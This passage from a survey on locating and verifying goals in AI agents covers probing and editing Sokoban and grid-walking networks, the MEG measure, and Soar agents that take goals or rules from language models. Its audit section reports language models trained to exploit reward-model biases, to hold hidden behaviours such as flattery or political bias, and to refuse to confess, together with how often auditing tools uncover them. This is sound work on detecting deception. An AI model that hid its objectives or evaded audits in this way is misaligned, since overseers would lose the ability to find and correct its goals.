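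Taufeeque and colleagues tested their interpretation by erasing what channels had stored from earlier steps. Erasing this memory in the 59 channels that hold planned paths cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing it in the other 37 channels cut the share by 10.5%, while erasing it in a random 37 of the path channels cut it by 41.3%. They also tried to change the network's next move, both by editing channels directly and by making edits based on probes. For box movements, the channel edits worked 86.3% of the time and the probe-based edits 82.5%. For the player's own movements, the success rates were 53.2% and 20.7%, partly because the player channels matter only when the player isn't pushing a box. They conclude that probes find a representation that is predictive but not causal. The player results support this better than the box results, where the two methods had similar success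 rates.

All this concerns plans, which come between a goal and an action. The network's goal of getting boxes onto targets seems to lie in the weights that extend paths backwards from each target. In that respect it resembles the condition in B1, the Soar rule that protected the pills without a goal entry.

The detailed reading also revealed a small mismatch between reward and goal. Training penalized the network 0.1 for every step, so it should prefer short routes. But the path channels contain no record of a path's length. The network normally picks a short route because that route's two ends meet first, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it take the longer of two paths. Someone who watched the network only on ordinary levels would have concluded that it preferred short routes.

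### Decoding a language model's destination

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied similar methods to a language-model agent, with weaker results. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, they gave OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid and asked it to walk to a goal square. Linear probes identified only 39.1% of squares on 11-by-11 maps. Probes with an extra layer identified 75.7% and placed the goal, on average, less than two squares from its true position.

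The maps decoded from the model's activations help explain its mistakes. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real map were right on the decoded map. So many of the wrong moves were sensible steps toward a goal that the model had represented in slightly the wrong place, which behaviour alone would not reveal.

After the model had finished reasoning, probes also predicted its next move correctly 66.5% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They predicted the next five moves correctly at most 7.3% of the time, so any long plan was either vague or something the probes could not detect.

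Arghal and colleagues then tried to change the model's moves by replacing activations with those from a map with the goal elsewhere. Editing one layer at the places where their probes had read the map had no effect. Edits worked only when they covered every layer at once, either at the text of the map or just before the answer. Replacing every layer's activations for the map comes close to giving the model a different map, so it reveals little about where the model represents its goal. Arghal and colleagues call the causal link between the activations and the moves an open challenge.

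The instruction doesn't seem to have been the only influence on the model's moves. When the researchers added a useless key to the grid, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. They suggest that the model had learned from games that keys mean progress.

### Auditing a model with a planted objective

Testing whether an audit works requires a model whose goal someone already knows. Marks and colleagues built one for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second network that scores answers in place of human raters and has systematic biases. According to Anthropic, this language model learned in training to exploit such biases and conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated it.

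*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. The exercise measured whether people could name the objective. Four teams are too few to estimate how often an audit would succeed, and a team cannot repeat the exercise once it knows the answer.

An AI investigator can try many times. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent that could chat with the target model, read its activations and search its training data solved the same puzzle in 13% of runs. It tended to stick with its first idea. Pooling the findings of many runs raised the success rate to 42%. Reading activations and searching the training data were key to solving the puzzle. But the researchers had developed the agent on this model, so it might do worse on another.

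Sheshadri and colleagues tested this kind of investigator more widely. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to confess. The investigator made ten guesses after each session and succeeded if one of them was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. The best additional tool had the model continue many varied pieces of raw text, outside the chat format, and raised the success rate to 58.0%. This tool doesn't need access to activations.

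Tools that look inside the model were less useful here than in the earlier game. Using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into components that people can label, the investigator found one model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 using chat alone and 15 using the raw-text tool. The models that were hardest to audit had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. On those models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

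An intervention can mislead an investigator. Another tool edits a model's activations to make its answers more honest, but it lowered the success rate to 22.3%. The edited models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed up these false confessions.

Researchers plant these behaviours in a short burst of extra training, which may leave clearer traces than a goal that develops gradually. This training can also fail to instil the behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models before testing a new method on them. Only seven showed their documented behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than a model without the planted behaviour. The method worked on all seven, but the screening had selected the models that showed their behaviour most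 clearly.

### Scoring a goal from behaviour alone

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure goals without opening the network. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), builds on Dennett's intentional stance and puts a number on how much ascribing a goal to a system helps to predict its behaviour:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_U}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

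Here $\pi$ is the observed behaviour and $U$ is a utility function that represents the suspected goal. $D$ is each decision, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is what the agent observes before making it, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options. The set $\Pi_U$ contains a model of behaviour for every level of skill at achieving $U$, each as random as that level of skill allows. The formula measures how much better the best of these models predicts the agent's decisions than random guessing does.

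Their example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best model for the goal "get the cheese" also gives that move a probability of 0.8, so the average logarithm of its predictions is

$$0.8\ln 0.8+0.2\ln 0.2\approx-0.50.$$

Random guessing gives $\ln\frac{1}{2}\approx-0.69$, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

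An inspector needs only a record of actions to estimate the score, so they could apply it to a Soar agent as easily as to a network. At its second choice, the six-rule robot can take the bottle, take the cup or wait, and it always takes the cup. The table compares it with a robot that always takes the bottle. The comparison assumes that the bottle is the only heavy object left.

| Robot always takes | Suspected goal | Best model's probability for that action | Score |
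|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | Put the cup away | 1 | $\ln 3\approx1.10$ |
| Cup | Leave the medicine alone | 1/2 | $\ln 1.5\approx0.41$ |
| Cup | Leave heavy objects alone | 1/2 | $\ln 1.5\approx0.41$ |
| Bottle | Leave the medicine alone | 1 | $\ln 3\approx1.10$ |

The obedient robot gets a low score for leaving the medicine alone because waiting would satisfy that goal equally well. Prohibitions will often score low, since they rule out one action and leave the rest open. The measure can't distinguish medicine from heavy objects unless the inspector adds a choice where the two differ. The score in the last row follows from the definition, though it looks absurd, because a robot that always does the opposite of a goal is just as predictable from that goal as one that always pursues it. MacDermott and colleagues point this out and suggest giving such behaviour a negative sign, which would make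 the score −1.10.

The same limits apply to networks. On CoinRun's training levels, "reach the coin" and "reach the end" predict the same moves, so they would get the same score. Arghal and colleagues mention two further objections to judging goals by behaviour. An agent may have a goal but lack the ability to achieve it, and an agent with a bad goal may behave well when that serves its purpose. The Soar robots in sets A and B behaved identically, so any given goal would get the same score for both sets, whatever their rules contained.

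### What an intervention can establish

| Evidence | Location | Route | Exclusivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze network | 11 channels hold the cheese's position. The preference for cheese is not pinned down | Copied or edited activations often redirect the mouse | Fails, because real cheese attracts the mouse more strongly than the edits |
| Sokoban networks | Many channels hold planned moves. The preference for targets seems to lie in the weights | Edits change single moves and whole solutions, and researchers can follow much of the process | Incomplete. Erasing the other channels also does some harm, and 21 of the 96 have no known meaning |
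| Language model on a grid | Probes find the goal's rough position | Edits to a single layer at the probed positions have no effect | Not shown |
| Hidden-objective audits | Usually a description of the objective, not a place in the network | Prompts can bring out the behaviour, but this does not trace the steps behind it | Not shown |
| MEG | None | None | None. Any goal that predicts the same actions equally well gets the same score |

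On the route test, the best of this work gives stronger evidence than a rule's label, which may be misleading. Bush and colleagues changed what the Sokoban network represented, and the network then solved the level in a different way.

How much an edit proves depends on how it was made. Setting one activation to +5.5 shows that the activation can redirect the mouse, but the network may never produce such a value on its own. Copying activations from another maze is more convincing because the network did produce them, though perhaps never in that combination. Erasing a channel tests whether the network needs it, but another mechanism can compensate and hide the effect.

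Exclusivity is harder to show for a network than for the six-rule robot, where every movement depended on the same two rules. A network's output usually depends on a great many weights, so finding one route to an action doesn't rule out others.

The inspector could start testing a household robot run by a learned policy by sticking a shampoo label on the pill bottle. If the arm still avoids the bottle, the label was not the reason, and the robot may be avoiding the bottle's colour or its place on the table. If the arm takes the bottle, the inspector can put the pill label back and copy in activations from the shampoo run, a few channels at a time, until the arm reaches for the pills. This would locate part of the network that responds to the label and affects the choice, but it would not show that the robot recognises medicine in a packet it has never seen.

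## Combining Soar with language models

The six-rule Soar robot recognises medicine only by the word "pills" on a label, which rule R1 tests for. If the owner leaves an asthma inhaler on the table, no rule marks it as medicine, and the robot puts it away with the cups. A language model would almost certainly classify the inhaler correctly. Adding one to the robot could supply that knowledge while leaving the choice of action to rules that an inspector can read.

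### What Soar agents lack

In his 2022 introduction, Laird rates Soar on the capabilities he thinks a human-like agent needs. Eight get a "yes", five a "partial" and two a "no". One "no" is for a sense of self and the other for core and common-sense knowledge. Soar's memories have held tens of millions of rules, facts and episodes, but nobody has loaded them with a large body of everyday knowledge, and Laird leaves open whether the architecture could represent and learn it. He adds that a harsher judge would rate many of the capabilities "partial" at best, because showing that one agent can do something doesn't prove that Soar agents can do it across all tasks.

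Laird's best example of progress is Rosie, a Soar agent that learns new tasks by talking with a human instructor. Rosie can learn a task as a goal to reach or as a procedure to follow. Learning from instruction helps an inspector, because the goal starts as a sentence from a known person. But Rosie understands only restricted English, and Laird writes that it can't get very far without close human guidance. Like other Soar agents, it does well on specific, well-defined tasks but can't extend its abilities beyond them on its own.

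### Asking a language model for goals

*Challenges in Grounding Language in the Real World* (2025) uses a language model in a Soar-style agent to supply common-sense knowledge, such as the steps for making scrambled eggs, and to translate free-form language into something the agent can act on. Earlier, Kirk, Wray and colleagues built a Soar agent that learned office tasks in simulation from human instruction, its own search and a language model's responses (*Integrating Diverse Knowledge Sources for Online One-shot Learning of Novel Tasks*, 2022).

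Their later system, STARS, uses the language model in place of the instructor as the main source of goals. Kirk, Wray and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Knowledge Extraction from LLMs for Task Learning through Agent Analysis*, don't name the agent they extend, but it appears to be Rosie. For a mug in the dish rack, it works like this:

1. The agent fills in a prompt template with the task, the object and its location. GPT-3 returns several descriptions of where the mug should end up.
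2. The agent simulates using each answer. It checks whether it can parse the sentence, whether it can see every object mentioned, and whether it can do what the sentence implies, such as grab the object.
3. If an answer fails, the agent sends it back with the reason, for example "No. Cannot see a cabinet", and collects new answers.
4. GPT-4 picks the most reasonable answer from those that remain.
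5. In the version with human approval, the agent asks the user whether the goal is right. If the user rejects every option, the user has to supply the goal.
6. The agent plans how to reach the goal and carries out the plan, and its architecture compiles the result into rules for next time.

The experiments used a simulated one-armed robot. Completion is the share of goals achieved, judged by where the user wanted things put.

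| Task | Objects | Template only, no approval | STARS, no approval | STARS with approval | Words needed from the user: template, then STARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy the kitchen | 35 | 52.5% | 77.5% | 100% | 403, then 127 |
| Store groceries | 15 | 66.7% | 94.4% | 100% | 92, then 44 |
| Organise an office | 12 | 35.7% | 92.9% | 100% | 184, then 60 |

The 100% figures are weak evidence for STARS. The template-only version also reached 100% with approval, because the user supplied a goal whenever the language model failed to. STARS reduces how much the user has to say, and most of the remaining replies are "yes" or "no".

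The agent's own checks account for much of the improvement. In the kitchen, more than 70% of the language model's answers would have failed if the robot had acted on them, and only 13% were both usable and what the user wanted. When Kirk and colleagues let GPT-4 choose from the unchecked answers, completion there was 40%, lower than with the template alone.

The checks don't establish whether a workable goal is the right one. Every goal that STARS used in the kitchen was at least reasonable, yet more than a fifth of the goals the experimenters intended went unachieved, mainly because the robot couldn't distinguish a clean mug from a dirty one and the experimenters had assumed that dishes on the table were dirty. Giving GPT-4 that assumption and a few similar facts raised completion to 92.5%.

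The household robot's language model might propose that the pill bottle should be in the cabinet with the door closed. The robot can parse that sentence, see both objects and grab the bottle, so the proposal passes all three checks. Only the owner's rejection or a rule such as R3 would stop it.

After learning with human approval, the agent completed every task a second time without contacting the language model. An inspector then needs to examine only the agent's rules and memories, though these include any mistakes the user approved.

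### Letting a language model write the rules

*NL2GenSym* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) has the language model write the Soar rules themselves. Acting as a generator, the model receives a problem in English, notes on Soar's syntax and a working set of sample rules, and writes rules that Soar then runs. A second prompt has the model act as a critic, reading the trace of the run and suggesting changes, and the cycle repeats. The best rules so far become examples for the next attempt.

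Yuan and colleagues tested this on 100 water-jug problems, such as measuring one litre with a three-litre jug and a five-litre jug. A run failed if it did not reach the target within 500,000 decisions.

| Source of the rules | All problems | Easy | Medium | Hard | Three jugs | Average decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 84% | 100% | 100% | 46.7% | 100% | 27,019 |
| Either language model, no example | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | None |
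| Gemini 2.5 Pro, one example | 55% | 76% | 76% | 20% | 55% | 20,344 |
| Qwen-Max, one example | 66% | 84% | 72% | 46.7% | 85% | 20,670 |
| NL2GenSym with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 96% | 92% | 76.7% | 80% | 14.1 |
| NL2GenSym with Qwen-Max | 91% | 96% | 92% | 86.7% | 90% | 15.8 |

The shortest solutions average about eight decisions, so the generated rules are efficient. But the handwritten rules were deliberately basic, and a good Soar programmer would surely have improved on them. The handwritten rules solved every problem outside the hard group, while the generated rules failed some in each group. NL2GenSym's overall lead comes entirely from the hard problems, where the handwritten rules tended to run out of time.

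Running the rules and criticising the result improved performance. Without the critic, the success rate fell by 23 percentage points and the average number of decisions rose to thousands of times the minimum. With it, the system found some sensible strategies. In one case, it used its rules to predict the result of each move and avoid returning to an earlier arrangement of water.

Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that these puzzles lack the ambiguity of real tasks, and that repeated revision is expensive and doesn't always improve the rules. Because the output is ordinary Soar code, an inspector can read it, trace it and, if the translator supports the features the code uses, pass it to a model checker.

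The execution test shows only that the rules reach the target. That is enough for a water-jug problem, which has an exact goal state and no forbidden moves. But if the household robot were tested on whether the table ended up empty, rules that put the pills away would pass and rules that obeyed the owner would fail. The critic might then recommend removing R3.

*Bootstrapping Cognitive Agents with a Large Language Model* (2024), which doesn't use Soar, includes a generated rule with this weakness. The rule ends the task of clearing a type of surface when all surfaces of that type are empty. The household robot would never meet that condition with the medicine still on the table. Builders want generated rules anyway because they can reduce an agent's reliance on the language model. On the task of finding an object, the paper's system averaged 917 tokens of language-model text, against 54,754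 for the comparison agent. It succeeded in all 15 trials, and in 12 of 15 without the language model.

A less direct method would put a readable document between the owner's words and the rules. *Eliciting Problem Specifications via Large Language Models* (Wray, Kirk and Laird, 2024) uses a language model to turn a description of a class of problems into a semi-formal specification for an existing reasoning system to work from. An inspector could compare that specification with the owner's request before the robot acts. *Applying Cognitive Design Patterns to General LLM Agents* (2025), by the same three researchers, instead applies ideas from cognitive architectures to language-model agents. Using those patterns doesn't give an agent Soar's readable rules, so the inspector would still face the problems of a scaffold around a language model.

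### From a query to the robot's arm

Suppose the builder gives the household robot an operator that queries a language model about whether an unfamiliar object is a medicine. If the answer is yes, a rule adds "medicine" to the object's kinds, as R1 does when a label reads "pills". The owner has left the inhaler on the table.

| Stage | What happens | What an inspector can check |
|---|---|---|
| Query | The robot sends "Is an inhaler a medicine?" | The rule that sent it and the exact words |
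| Answer | The language model returns "Yes, it delivers medicine for asthma" | The text, and whether it changes when the question is repeated or reworded. The inspector can't follow the steps that produced it |
| Interpretation | The robot's parser produces the entry "inhaler: medicine" | Whether the entry matches the sentence |
| Checks on the situation | The robot confirms that it knows the words and can see an inhaler | Whether these checks passed, but they don't test whether the answer is true |
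| Approval | The owner confirms the answer | What the owner said, but not whether the owner is right |
| Storage | The robot saves the entry and its source | Both |
| Action | R3 matches the entry against the never-move instruction and prohibits the move | The whole route, as for the pill bottle |

A wrong answer passes through these stages in the same way. If the language model returns "No, it is a breathing aid" and the owner agrees without thinking, the robot puts the inhaler away and its trace contains no fault. The inspector can tell exactly how the robot used the answer, but needs a source outside the robot, such as a pharmacist's list, to check whether the answer was true.

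Model checking can still show which properties hold when the language model answers wrongly. The inspector can leave the answer uncontrolled in the model, as with the label that might turn out of view, so that the checker tries both "yes" and "no". The property "the robot never moves the inhaler" then fails, because the answer may be "no". But if answers can only add the kind "medicine", the robot never moves the pill bottle while its label is in view, whatever the language model returns. A wrong "no" then can't cancel R1's mark on the pills, though a wrong "yes" might leave a salt cellar on the table. If the builder lets answers overwrite the mark, one wrong "no" could let the robot move the pills.

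Timing is another risk. Laird reports that Soar can make a decision in about 50 milliseconds, and a reply from a language model will often take longer. Until the reply arrives, nothing prohibits moving the inhaler, so R2 must not propose moving an object that the robot hasn't classified yet.

Correcting a stored answer may also come too late. If the robot has already learned a chunk from a wrong "no", it may keep putting inhalers away even after the builder changes the entry to "yes".

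### Constraints that conflict with a goal

When a language model supplies a goal, something has to compare it with the owner's standing instructions. Kirk and colleagues say they are separately studying how an agent that learns from instruction can also follow laws and social norms. The Soar group has been interested in this since at least 2017, when Naylor and Laird wrote *Opportunities and Challenges for Incorporating Runtime Ethical Constraints into a Learning Agent*.

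Wray, Jones and Laird (2023), in *Computational-level Analysis of Constraint Compliance for General Intelligence*, divide constraint compliance into five steps. The household robot would encode "never move the medicine", recognise that the rule applies this evening, identify the bottle it refers to, take the rule into account when choosing an action, and deal with any conflict. Their Soar prototype, which they call limited and preliminary, concentrates on the last three steps.

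The prototype represents constraints as goals, so a speed limit becomes the goal of staying below it. An inspector who listed the household robot's goals would then find the instruction about medicine alongside the goal of a clear table, which helps with the location test. If two constraints clash, such as the speed limit and the need to get a patient to hospital, their preferences conflict and Soar reaches an impasse.

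To resolve the conflict that the impasse reveals, the agent needs to know that saving a life matters more than the speed limit. The prototype can ask its instructor for this kind of knowledge. A language model could also supply it, but then a component that the inspector can't read would decide how much weight to give the owner's "never".

Jones and Wray (2024), in *Toward Constraint Compliant Goal Formulation and Planning*, report a version that runs end to end in Soar, with "placeholder" solutions for each step. Their test agent patrols a simulated warehouse and should avoid squares occupied by people. They encode this norm as a cost in some runs and as a prohibition in others.

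In the simplest example, the planner picks the route with the lower score, where walking around a person scores 4 and walking straight through the person's square scores 2 plus a penalty. The robot therefore goes straight through if the penalty is 1 and around if it is 3. Over a full patrol, the penalty had to exceed 4 in one layout and 8 in another before the robot avoided people. A penalty of 6 would work in the first layout but not in the second, so an inspector can't tell how the robot will behave from the penalty without knowing the layout. If "never move the medicine" is written as a finite penalty, the robot will still move the pills whenever leaving them in place adds more than the penalty to its score. A prohibition would rule that out, but if walking through people were prohibited, the planner might find no route at all when people block every way through.

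The latest work, *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints* (Jones, Wray and Laird, 2026), is mostly a list of requirements. It identifies seven types of knowledge that an agent needs to resolve conflicts its designers didn't foresee. It illustrates them with Python simulations of an autonomous ship but does not implement a Soar agent.

In one simulation, a sailor has fallen overboard and the ship is running low on fuel. Under a policy that weighed the rescue against returning to port, the ship sometimes turned back after spotting the sailor. Adding a duty never to abandon a sailor once spotted barely changed the overall results across 1,000 runs. Jones and colleagues conclude that an agent's preferences must be able to depend on details such as whether it has found the person yet. They relied on their own judgment of what people would expect of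 the ship and did not survey anyone.

Another of the seven requirements is what Jones and colleagues call knowledge of information quality. The ship receives a memo that more merchant vessels now carry water cannons against pirates, and it should trust a memo from its command more than a random post on social media. Similarly, a robot that stores "inhaler: medicine" without recording whether the owner or a language model supplied it can't use the source to judge how far to trust that label. Jones and colleagues reviewed ten earlier approaches and found none that fully met all seven requirements.

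| Work | What runs | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues, 2024 | A simulated robot that learns goals from a language model | Obtaining context, such as which dishes are dirty, from the user |
| Yuan and colleagues, 2025 | Generated Soar rules for water-jug problems | Tests on practical tasks |
| Wray and colleagues, 2023 | A partial Soar prototype for following constraints | General methods for the five steps |
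| Jones and Wray, 2024 | All the steps in Soar, in simple form, for a warehouse patrol | More capable methods for each step |
| Jones and colleagues, 2026 | Python simulations of conflicts at sea | An agent with the seven types of knowledge |

### What an agent could report about its reasoning

Jones and colleagues expect an agent facing an unfamiliar conflict to need metacognition, for instance to reconsider whether to treat a duty as a cost. Soar's impasses and substates support some metacognition, but Laird rates it as only "partial" in Soar. The built-in support covers reasoning about actions, and an agent needs extra knowledge to reason about anything else, such as what it knows.

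If the owner asks the six-rule robot why it left the bottle, the robot's own rules can't read R3's prohibition to answer, even though the prohibition appears in the inspector's trace. The builder could add a rule that repeats R3's conditions and prints an explanation, but the explanation would be false if somebody later changed R3 and forgot to update the copy.

In 2025, Laird, Lebiere, Rosenbloom and Stocco proposed adding metacognition to the Common Model of Cognition. Their second paper, *Unified, Comprehensive Metacognition within the Common Model of Cognition*, is in press for a 2026 conference. Both papers are about the shared model, so neither by itself gives a Soar agent any new ability.

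If a future version of Soar copied prohibitions and their causes into working memory, the robot could answer the owner from the same record that an inspector uses. But other rules could then react to a prohibition, perhaps by proposing a way around it, which would make it harder to check how the instruction led to the action. If a language model turned the record into English, the inspector would also have to check the English against the record. In the inhaler case, even a perfect report could list only the rule, the stored entry, the query and the language model's answer, because the robot has no record of how the model produced that answer.
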